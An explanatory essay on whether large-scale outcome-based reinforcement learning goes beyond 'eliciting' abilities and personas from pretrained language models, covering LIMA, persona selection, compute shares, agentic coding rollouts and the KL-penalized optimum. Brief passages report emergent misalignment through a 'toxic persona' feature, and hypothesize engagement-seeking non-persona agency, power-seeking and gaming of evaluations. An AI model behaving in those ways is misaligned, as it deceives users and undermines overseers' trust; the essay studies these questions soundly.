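# Whether large-scale outcome-based reinforcement learning will outgrow the elicitation account

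## The elicitation account and the training it was fitted to

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, give useful answers and finish tasks. The elicitation account is the view that this further training mainly draws out abilities and characters the network already had after learning to predict text. The researchers who developed it worked mostly with models that had received rather little further training. Developers now use much more of it, having models attempt long tasks and rewarding them when the result passes a check. It is not obvious that the account applies to this heavier training.

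### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token in a document, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting well takes more than spelling and grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it well, a model needs the procedure for multiplying multi-digit numbers.

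The network this stage produces is a base model, and the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs are its pretrained prior. A base model makes a poor assistant if a user simply types in a question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that such models repeat the question, make up further questions or add background, and that any answers they do give may be incoherent or not very helpful.

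Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the base model to reproduce the answers. One pair might be the question "How to cook an omelette?" and a wikiHow article on omelettes.

Preference tuning trains the model to give responses that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose the model writes two replies to a question about a persistent headache, one that only lists painkillers and one that also says when to see a doctor. If annotators keep picking the fuller kind, the model will write it more often.

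Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the checked result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it. For example, a developer might give the model a code repository with a failing test. The model reads files, reasons, edits the code and reruns it, and this whole attempt is one rollout. The rollout earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, and training makes the choices in rewarded rollouts more probable. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that somebody wrote, and preference tuning favors answers that a person, or a stand-in for one, likes. Outcome-based training gives full reward to any method that works, including one nobody would have thought to write down. This is the main reason to wonder whether an account built on the earlier stages also holds for this one.

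### A thousand examples

The best-known early version of the account is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. They reasoned that if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

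"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, roughly 750,000 tokens. Most of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The training used no reinforcement learning or preference data. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard, and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

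A smaller experiment in the same paper is arguably stronger evidence. LIMA's training set contained no conversation longer than one exchange, yet the model could hold one: in ten live conversations, Zhou and colleagues rated 45.2 percent of its turns excellent. When they retrained it with 30 dialogues added, the excellent share rose to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are surely too few to teach conversation from nothing, so the model must have more or less acquired the ability in pretraining.

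That inference seems sound for conversation, but the results are weaker support for the general hypothesis. Crowd workers still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57 percent of comparisons. The test prompts leaned toward advice, recipes and creative writing, where the quality of an answer depends heavily on its format. And although 1,000 examples were enough to produce a decent assistant, a million episodes of some other training might still add something. Zhou and colleagues found that response quality in a 7-billion-parameter model stayed flat with up to 16 times as many examples, but the added examples were also answers to copy. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about this line of work, that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree but that this does not validate the hypothesis.

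### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Lin and colleagues sought more direct evidence by examining where a tuned model departs from its base model. The tuned model answers a query *q* with tokens *o*₁, *o*₂, and so on, always taking the most probable one. At each position *t*, the experimenters give the base model the query plus *o*₁ to *o*ₜ₋₁ and record the rank of *o*ₜ among its predictions for the next token. They call this the base rank, η. A position with η = 1 is unshifted, since both models would have picked the same token. Positions with η of 2 or 3 are marginal, and those with η above 3 are shifted.

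Over 1,000 queries, 77.7 percent of tokens were unshifted and 92.2 percent were within the base model's top three. Results were similar across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2 with its chat version, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", and shifts became less frequent later in the answer. In one example about a dog breed, the answer "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all unshifted.

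If tuning mostly changes manner, a prompt might do the same work. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed preamble of 1,011 tokens, made up of general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of a polished assistant, and put it in front of every query to an untouched base model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The averages were:

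| Base model | Plain question template | Three-example prompt | Official tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For two of the three base models, the prompt did slightly better than the official tuning.

The prompting result is stronger than the token comparison because it requires the base model to produce the whole answer itself. In the token comparison, the base model receives the tuned model's text up to each position, so one shifted token can account for the whole difference between two answers. If the tuned model opens with "sorry" where the base model would have complied, the rest of the refusal may well count as unshifted, since any competent predictor can continue an apology that has already begun. Long reasoning makes the problem worse. At the rate Lin and colleagues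 measured, a 10,000-token rollout would contain about 780 shifted tokens, and any of these might be the step that turned a failure into a success.

Both papers studied lightly tuned models. LIMA, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-2-chat also had preference tuning. Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, and in their evaluation the open models, including the prompted ones, were weak on coding and mathematics. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is easiest to run in those areas because a program can most easily check the results.

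### The persona selection model

The fullest current statement of the elicitation account, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, is about character more than knowledge. They start from the fact that text is full of real and invented people. To continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them believes and wants. Marks and colleagues call a character simulated this way a persona. When somebody uses an AI assistant, the software places the question in a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. According to the persona selection model, the Assistant is another persona, which later training selects and refines. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several writers from 2022 onward.

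*The persona selection model* gives the formal version of the account. In this version, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. A training episode that reinforces answer *y* to input *x* is evidence for hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y*, so these gain weight and rival hypotheses lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can change which Assistant appears. One predicts the system's behavior by asking what this Assistant would do.

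Part of the evidence for the elicitation account is that some of the Assistant's internal representations resemble those of characters in stories. There would be no particular reason to expect this if later training had built the Assistant from nothing. Researchers look for such resemblances with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 becomes active when the model fails to reveal something it knows, and also in stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. Marks and colleagues add that an autoencoder fitted to a base model typically still works on the tuned version.

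Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a case where such a feature drives a change in behaviour. They fitted an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow domains, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). They identified the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and tested them by adding or subtracting the corresponding direction. Adding the most effective one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining documents, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified a kind of character that was already in the model.

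Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also found something close to the Assistant in a base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, they had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activity for each role. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters to serious professional ones, and the default Assistant was almost at the professional end. For Gemma 2 27B, whose base and tuned versions are both public, they repeated the analysis on the base model and got nearly identical dimensions. They fed the base model role-play written by the tuned model, so the match shows only that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them. Their steering experiments add a little evidence, since pushing pretrained models along the axis mostly produced helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

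All of this evidence has a selection problem, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features created by later training, in which case researchers will keep finding the inherited ones. An autoencoder fitted to pretraining data, like the one Wang and colleagues used, seems especially likely to miss a direction that only fine-tuning produced. Some features specific to tuned models exist, such as those related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions, but they made up under 1 percent of the total in one study that Marks and colleagues cite.

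A commenter in the discussion under *The persona selection model* raised a different objection, that the theory explains much of its evidence only after the fact. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so one could also have counted it as a success for the theory if training on insecure code had left a model's character intact. A co-author of the post replied that the code in question looked egregious, and cited a cleaner case in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if it lived in the 19th century. The commenter admitted that the bird case was harder to explain away. The general objection still holds, and predictions registered in advance would be stronger evidence than the examples collected so far.

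### Three claims that share a name

People who say that later training "just elicits" can mean quite different things. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of the confusion to unrelated kinds of evidence, which show that a model can be adapted with a few examples, changes to a few of its parameters, or a good prompt. Terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" have also lacked precise definitions. It helps to separate three claims, roughly in order of strength.

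The weakest claim is that later training adds only a small amount of information to the model, whether one counts examples, altered parameters or bits. LIMA is evidence for this claim about the kind of training it used. But a small amount of information can matter a great deal.

A stronger claim is that the base model could already do everything the trained model can, if sampled often enough. This claim is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts, because a base model gives every token some probability above zero and could in principle emit any text. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.001 and a thousand attempts, this is about 63 percent. If *p* is one in a trillion, it is only about one in a billion for the same number of attempts, so a trained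 model that solves the problem every time has gained something that sampling could not have found in practice. Training can also make a behaviour more reliable when the base model could already produce it. Lambert notes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that fine-tuning a model on data for a given personality produces a more robust character than prompting for it does.

The strictest claim is that fine-tuning is equivalent to conditioning the base model on evidence. Given some text, a base model implicitly represents hypotheses about where it came from, such as what sort of author wrote it. On this claim, each training example only changes the weights on those hypotheses. The trained model would still be a pure predictor of text, but it would assign different probabilities to who is writing.

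Marks and colleagues think this last claim is somewhat too strong, based on an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model an unfinished message, written in the user's voice, that promised a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while its base model typically split about evenly across many variants. A model that only predicted what users write would have no obvious reason to favour the result the Assistant would prefer, although one can still argue that the Assistant's traits have affected how the model writes other voices.

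None of the three claims guarantees the others. The syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools takes little information to specify, but a base model that has never seen it will hardly ever produce it by chance, so training adds little information even though sampling would not have found the syntax. A model might also go from one success in a thousand to near certainty on a very wide range of problems. Sampling could already have found every solution, but the training may have had to supply a good deal of information about which attempts to prefer. Strong enough evidence can also make a behaviour common even if no practical amount of plain sampling would have produced it, so conditioning could be the right description even where sampling fails.

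### Capabilities and goals

The elicitation account makes a claim about capabilities, that the base model could already do what the trained model does, and a claim about goals, that the aims behind the trained model's behaviour belong to a persona drawn from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested what models could answer and in what style, so their results provide little evidence about aims. The persona selection model is mostly about aims, and it explicitly allows for new capabilities. For example, Marks and colleagues describe the tool-calling case as the model learning that the Assistant knows this syntax.

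So the capability claim can be false even if the goal claim is true. If reinforcement learning taught a model proof techniques that its base model would not have produced in a billion samples, the model might still use them as a conscientious research assistant would, with no aims beyond those of that character.

The reverse can also happen. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant that its developer has trained to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch between personas it can already simulate until it finds one that holds the user's attention. Each persona would behave in character, and none need care about engagement. Yet the system as a whole would pursue engagement, with hardly any new ability beyond a simple rule for switching. This would be a mild form of non-persona agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that comes from the model but not from any character it simulates.

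Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, lists as open questions whether later training already gives models goals of this kind and whether longer and more intensive training will make them less persona-like. Behaviour alone may not settle these questions, since the author who answered comments on the post wrote that power-seeking or the gaming of evaluations could come from a persona or from an agency that belongs to no persona. A jump in test scores is evidence about the capability claim but not about the model's aims.

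## How much outcome-based reinforcement learning is now done

Until about two years ago, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which covers all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The balance began to change around September 2024 with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to work on a problem at length before answering. Post-training had used so little compute that developers could triple it without adding much to the total, and Epoch AI estimates that this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that this kind of training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1 percent of pretraining compute to parity in eight months, and further growth would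 then require multiplying the whole training budget.

### What developers have disclosed

Few developers have published figures since then, and the figures vary widely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December, reports a budget of more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. The introduction applies this figure to post-training as a whole, while the results section applies it to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rule-based checks for reasoning and agent tasks, but a reward model graded answers to general requests against rubrics, so not all of the reinforcement learning was outcome-based in the strict sense.

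According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for its previous coding model, starting from the same pretrained model. The company says post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor did not name the base model in the announcement, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison.

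Three months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported that 85 percent of compute goes into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's own training, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. However, the additional training includes continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, mostly in code. The elicitation account already holds that pretraining supplies abilities, so this part of the 85 percent does not challenge it. Cursor has not published the split between continued pretraining and RL. Moonshot's post congratulating Cursor on the earlier Composer 2, reproduced in Willison (2026), mentioned "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" but gave no amounts.

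These figures all come from the developers themselves. Cursor also has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, since it advertises Composer 2.5 as "an open base with proprietary intelligence".

The largest developers have disclosed less. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. That ratio doesn't show how large either budget was relative to pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone, based on the claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base model. Epoch AI likewise thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Both are outside inferences, and neither gives reinforcement learning's share of OpenAI's compute.

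No such share appears to be public for any 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial summary, lists the post-training compute of DeepSeek's V4 models as unspecified but comparable in scale to V3.2's. The available descriptions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 use other units. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, for example, reports that the agentic training ran in 51 million small virtual machines.

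There is some reason to expect reinforcement learning's share of compute to rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that split fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning in different proportions. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. At small budgets, the pretrained model was too weak for extra reinforcement learning to make up for the lost pretraining. Kimi K2.5 has about 50,000 times as many parameters, so these percentages probably do not apply to it, but the best share might still rise with the budget.

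### Why the shares are hard to compare

A share of compute depends on the size of the base model as well as on the amount of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so pretraining it takes relatively little compute. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model is likely smaller than proprietary models of similar ability. If Cursor had put the same compute into a base model that took ten times as much to pretrain, the share would have been 36 percent instead of 85. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, so the share for that model could be lower even if Cursor does more reinforcement learning.

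The size of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining also depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic operations or chip time. In reinforcement learning the model has to write many attempts at each task, one token at a time, which leaves more of a chip's capacity idle than pretraining does, where the model can process all the tokens of a document at once. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and at 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning, so these numbers are rough. At 30 percent and 10 percent, the same number of operations takes three times as much chip time in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's figure refers to cost. If that means chip time, then at those speeds reinforcement learning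 that cost 10 percent as much as pretraining involved only about 3 percent as many operations.

It is also unclear which training to count. For V3.2, DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to make specialist models in domains such as mathematics and agentic coding. It then trained the final model on data from the specialists and ran more reinforcement learning. The specialists' training didn't directly change the final model's parameters, so one could reasonably include it or leave it out. DeepSeek's V4 relies on specialists even more. As *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains, the merged model writes its own responses and is trained to make them more like what the specialists would have written. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* describe a similar process with nine specialists. In these cases, the final model may never go through most of the trial and error included in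 the training budget.

Total spending is an even less reliable guide. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which are smaller companies. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Researchers can learn a lot from a discarded reinforcement learning experiment without changing the model they ship.

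The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that a long rollout may provide very little information. Even an exact share would therefore measure effort rather than how much the model learned. The figures do show that some developers now give models far more of this training than the models behind the elicitation account received, but they don't show whether the extra training adds anything new.

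### From single answers to long tasks

The tasks have changed along with the budgets. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell them training tasks. They describe an environment as the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, and a task as an instruction plus a grader that scores the attempt. Most mathematics problems barely need an environment, since the model can reason and write down an answer, and a program can compare it with the correct one.

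Developers started with mathematics and coding, and have since added imitations of websites and office software. A model might have to search a copy of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, or build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. Several interviewees expected growth in office work and longer tasks, and one thought mathematics might be shrinking. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 to make. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, though this is a budget for building tasks, not a measure of compute.

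DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 agent tasks for V3.2. Around 50,000 were questions to answer by searching the web, and nearly 25,000 were software problems from GitHub. For the software problems, an automated agent set up each project, and DeepSeek kept it only if the known fix made failing tests pass without breaking any others. For another 4,417 tasks, an agent created the environment, including the tools and the checking program. One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan. Finding such an itinerary takes a lot of searching, but a program can check one almost instantly.

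Other developers describe collections of similar size. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) mentions more than 100,000 coding tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. To create one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase. The model then has to reimplement the feature and is graded by whether the existing tests pass.

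Developers choose tasks partly by how often the model already succeeds, because training can't reinforce one attempt over another if every attempt gets the same score. DeepSeek kept only those tasks in its invented environments that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

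Training a model only on tasks it can already sometimes do does not settle the matter in favor of the elicitation account, because the developer measures success with the current model, which may have had a great deal of training since it was a base model. One interviewee described tasks with a success rate of zero that became learnable after some training on easier ones. After enough rounds of this, a model could learn to solve problems that its base model would practically never have solved.

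### One rollout from start to finish

Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes the model's agentic training, which started with continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, and a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that Composer 2.5 was trained the same way. Cursor's researchers also gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted text better beforehand earned more reward afterwards. This result doesn't favor the elicitation account by much, because the extra knowledge could have given reinforcement learning more to draw out or helped the model acquire new skills.

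The reinforcement learning stage used tasks that imitate real sessions in Cursor's editor. A bug report from CursorBench, the company's internal test set, illustrates this kind of work. A user says that a program reported failure after three attempts at a scoring job, even though the second and third had succeeded. The user points to the code and the server logs and asks for a fix. The code looks fine, and the logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a build tool that translates one line so that an error from an earlier attempt remains in later ones.

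For a training task, the system starts a virtual machine with the codebase and gives the model the request, some information about recent files, and a description of its tools. The model can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web. It picks each action *a*ᵢ by sampling from

π(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *a*₁, *y*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt and each *y* is what came back from an earlier tool call. An entry in the logs can therefore change which file the model opens next. The system runs a fixed number of separate rollouts for each task and never trains on the same task twice.

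A long rollout can overflow the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. When this happens, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from the summary. On hard tasks it often does this several times. The summaries are part of the rollout, and training affects them too.

At the end, a grader scores the result for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the other six. So a summary that kept the crucial clue becomes more likely, along with the fix it led to, and a summary that lost the clue becomes less likely.

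Outcome-based reward is crude, because a successful rollout can contain many bad steps. Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a method that targets individual mistakes. It inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, so this part of the training doesn't depend on the outcome.

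Composer 2 also received auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The researchers added some of these during training, when they saw unwanted behavior develop. For example, the model started leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. A further penalty discouraged wasted effort:

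C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)).

Here *x* combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty for the first three units of effort is 2 points, while going from 99 units to 102 adds only 0.3. The model learns to be quick on easy tasks and can still keep working on hard ones.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, it scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5, although Kimi scored only 65.1 in Cursor's own setup. The gain seems largest on work that resembles the training. Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning both contributed, so the scores alone cannot show how much reinforcement learning added, though *Composer 2 Technical Report* also reports that success over repeated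 attempts rose during reinforcement learning.

### How this differs from preference tuning

| | Preference tuning | Outcome-based training on agentic tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of reward | People's judgments, or a model of them | Tests and other checks on the result, often with smaller rewards for style |
| Length of an attempt | Usually one reply | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens |
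| Decisions before the reward | The content and wording of the reply | Up to hundreds of tool calls, each of which can affect the next |
| Exploration | Different replies to the same prompt | Different methods, with feedback from the environment along the way |
| KL penalty | Usually important | Sometimes weak or absent |

A handful of Composer 2.5's longest rollouts would contain more text than LIMA's entire training set. Tool use also changes how a model explores. A chat model can try another way of phrasing its advice, but an agent can run the program, read an error message it could not have predicted, and change its approach. If the new approach works, training reinforces a way of acting on information from outside the model.

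The KL penalty discourages a model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is useful in preference tuning because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people judged, and a language model that moves too far from them may find bad answers that score well. When the reward depends on correctness, there is less need to keep the model close to where it started, because a correct proof is correct however unusual it looks. DeepSeek found that for domains such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. Cursor kept a KL term for Composer 2, so developers do not always remove it for heavy reinforcement learning.

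When a preference-tuned model in the older evidence stays close to its base model, that may be partly because the developer penalized it for moving away. A model trained without that penalty that still resembled its base model would be better evidence for the elicitation account.

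## How reward reshapes what a pretrained model does

When the training objective includes a KL penalty, the best possible trained model is the base model with its probabilities reweighted toward outputs that earn reward. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the elicitation account, but it describes an ideal end point, and real training can miss that point or never start improving the model.

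### The penalized objective and its optimum

Let π₀(*x*) be the probability that a base model gives to a complete output *x*, such as an answer or a rollout, and let *r*(*x*) be the reward for that output. The aim of training is to find the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(π, π₀).

Here E is the average over outputs that π produces, and KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over the same outputs. The KL term is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and it grows as π assigns more probability to outputs that are unlikely under π₀. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward offsets a given departure from the base model.

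Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the optimum is

π′(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With π′ defined this way, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π, π′).

*Z* does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π′.

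Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model's correct solutions to an equation use substitution three times as often as elimination. At the optimum, correct solutions are more common overall, but the ratio of substitution to elimination is still three to one.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π′ is the posterior. If the reward is 0 or 1 and β is very small, the posterior is almost exactly the distribution produced by sampling from the base model and discarding every failure. Therefore, for this idealized training, one can prove the strictest claim of the elicitation account, that fine-tuning is equivalent to conditioning the base model on evidence.

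Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the outputs that earn the most reward, and if several tie, any split among them is equally optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarization and code generation in which text became repetitive or less fluent. They were writing about RLHF, and even there they admitted that the Bayesian view did not explain some regularities, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments.

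### How rare a success can be

With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 when β is 0.1. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, successes get a weight of 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 22.0 and failures keep a weight of 0.999, so the new success rate is 22.0/(22.0 + 0.999), or about 0.96.

| Success rate of the base model | Optimum with β = 0.1 | Optimum with β = 0.05 |
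| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | above 0.99999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rate of exactly zero stays at zero however small β is, but language models almost never assign a rate of zero, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities makes them all positive. "Absent from the prior" therefore has to mean too rare to find in a stated number of attempts. It takes about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens with probability *p*.

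*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts in total. If DeepSeek had spent all of them on a single problem that the base model solved once in a billion attempts, the chance of even one success would have been about 0.5 percent, so a solution that rare was effectively absent for this run.

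The KL coefficient in the same run was 0.001. If the formula applied exactly, the odds of success would increase by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards, so this figure shouldn't be taken literally, but a penalty this weak can hardly keep the model close to the base model's behavior. In practice, the limit is whether any rollout succeeds at all.

### A hundred steps in a row

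Long tasks make it harder to say what counts as elicitation. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.90, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.90¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. If training raises the rate per step to 0.99, that probability rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 10% relative improvement on each step makes the model almost 14,000 times as likely to finish.

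One can fairly call this elicitation, since the base model could already do every step. About 26,000 attempts would give it an even chance of completing the whole task at least once. The formula also allows for a gain of this size, since with β = 0.1 it raises a success rate from 0.000027 to 0.37.

But if the task has 200 steps, the base model needs about a billion attempts for an even chance of succeeding once, while the trained model succeeds on 13 percent of its attempts. Judged by repeated sampling, the same change therefore looks like elicitation on a short task and like a new ability on a long one. It seems more accurate to call it a gain in reliability, and to state the task length and the number of attempts when comparing the two models.

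The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. Suppose the base model instead misreads the instructions in one task out of ten and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It still averages 0.90 per step, yet it completes 90 percent of tasks. Or suppose ten of the hundred steps require a technique that the model doesn't know. If it fails those ten every time and gets the rest right, its average is again 0.90, but it never completes the task, and training would have to supply the technique. The average success rate per step is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them. Real agents can also notice and fix mistakes, so a failed step need not ruin the attempt, and training may partly teach them how to recover.

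### When every attempt fails

A common algorithm for outcome-based training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model makes *G* attempts *y*₁, …, *y*_G at the same prompt *x*, and each attempt gets an advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Leaving aside the KL term and some safeguards, the update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

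(1/*G*) Σᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*),

where ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the direction that makes attempt *y*ᵢ more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1, but a lone success among 16 has an advantage of 3.9. Cursor left this division out, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, because it greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when all the attempts in a group are equally correct.

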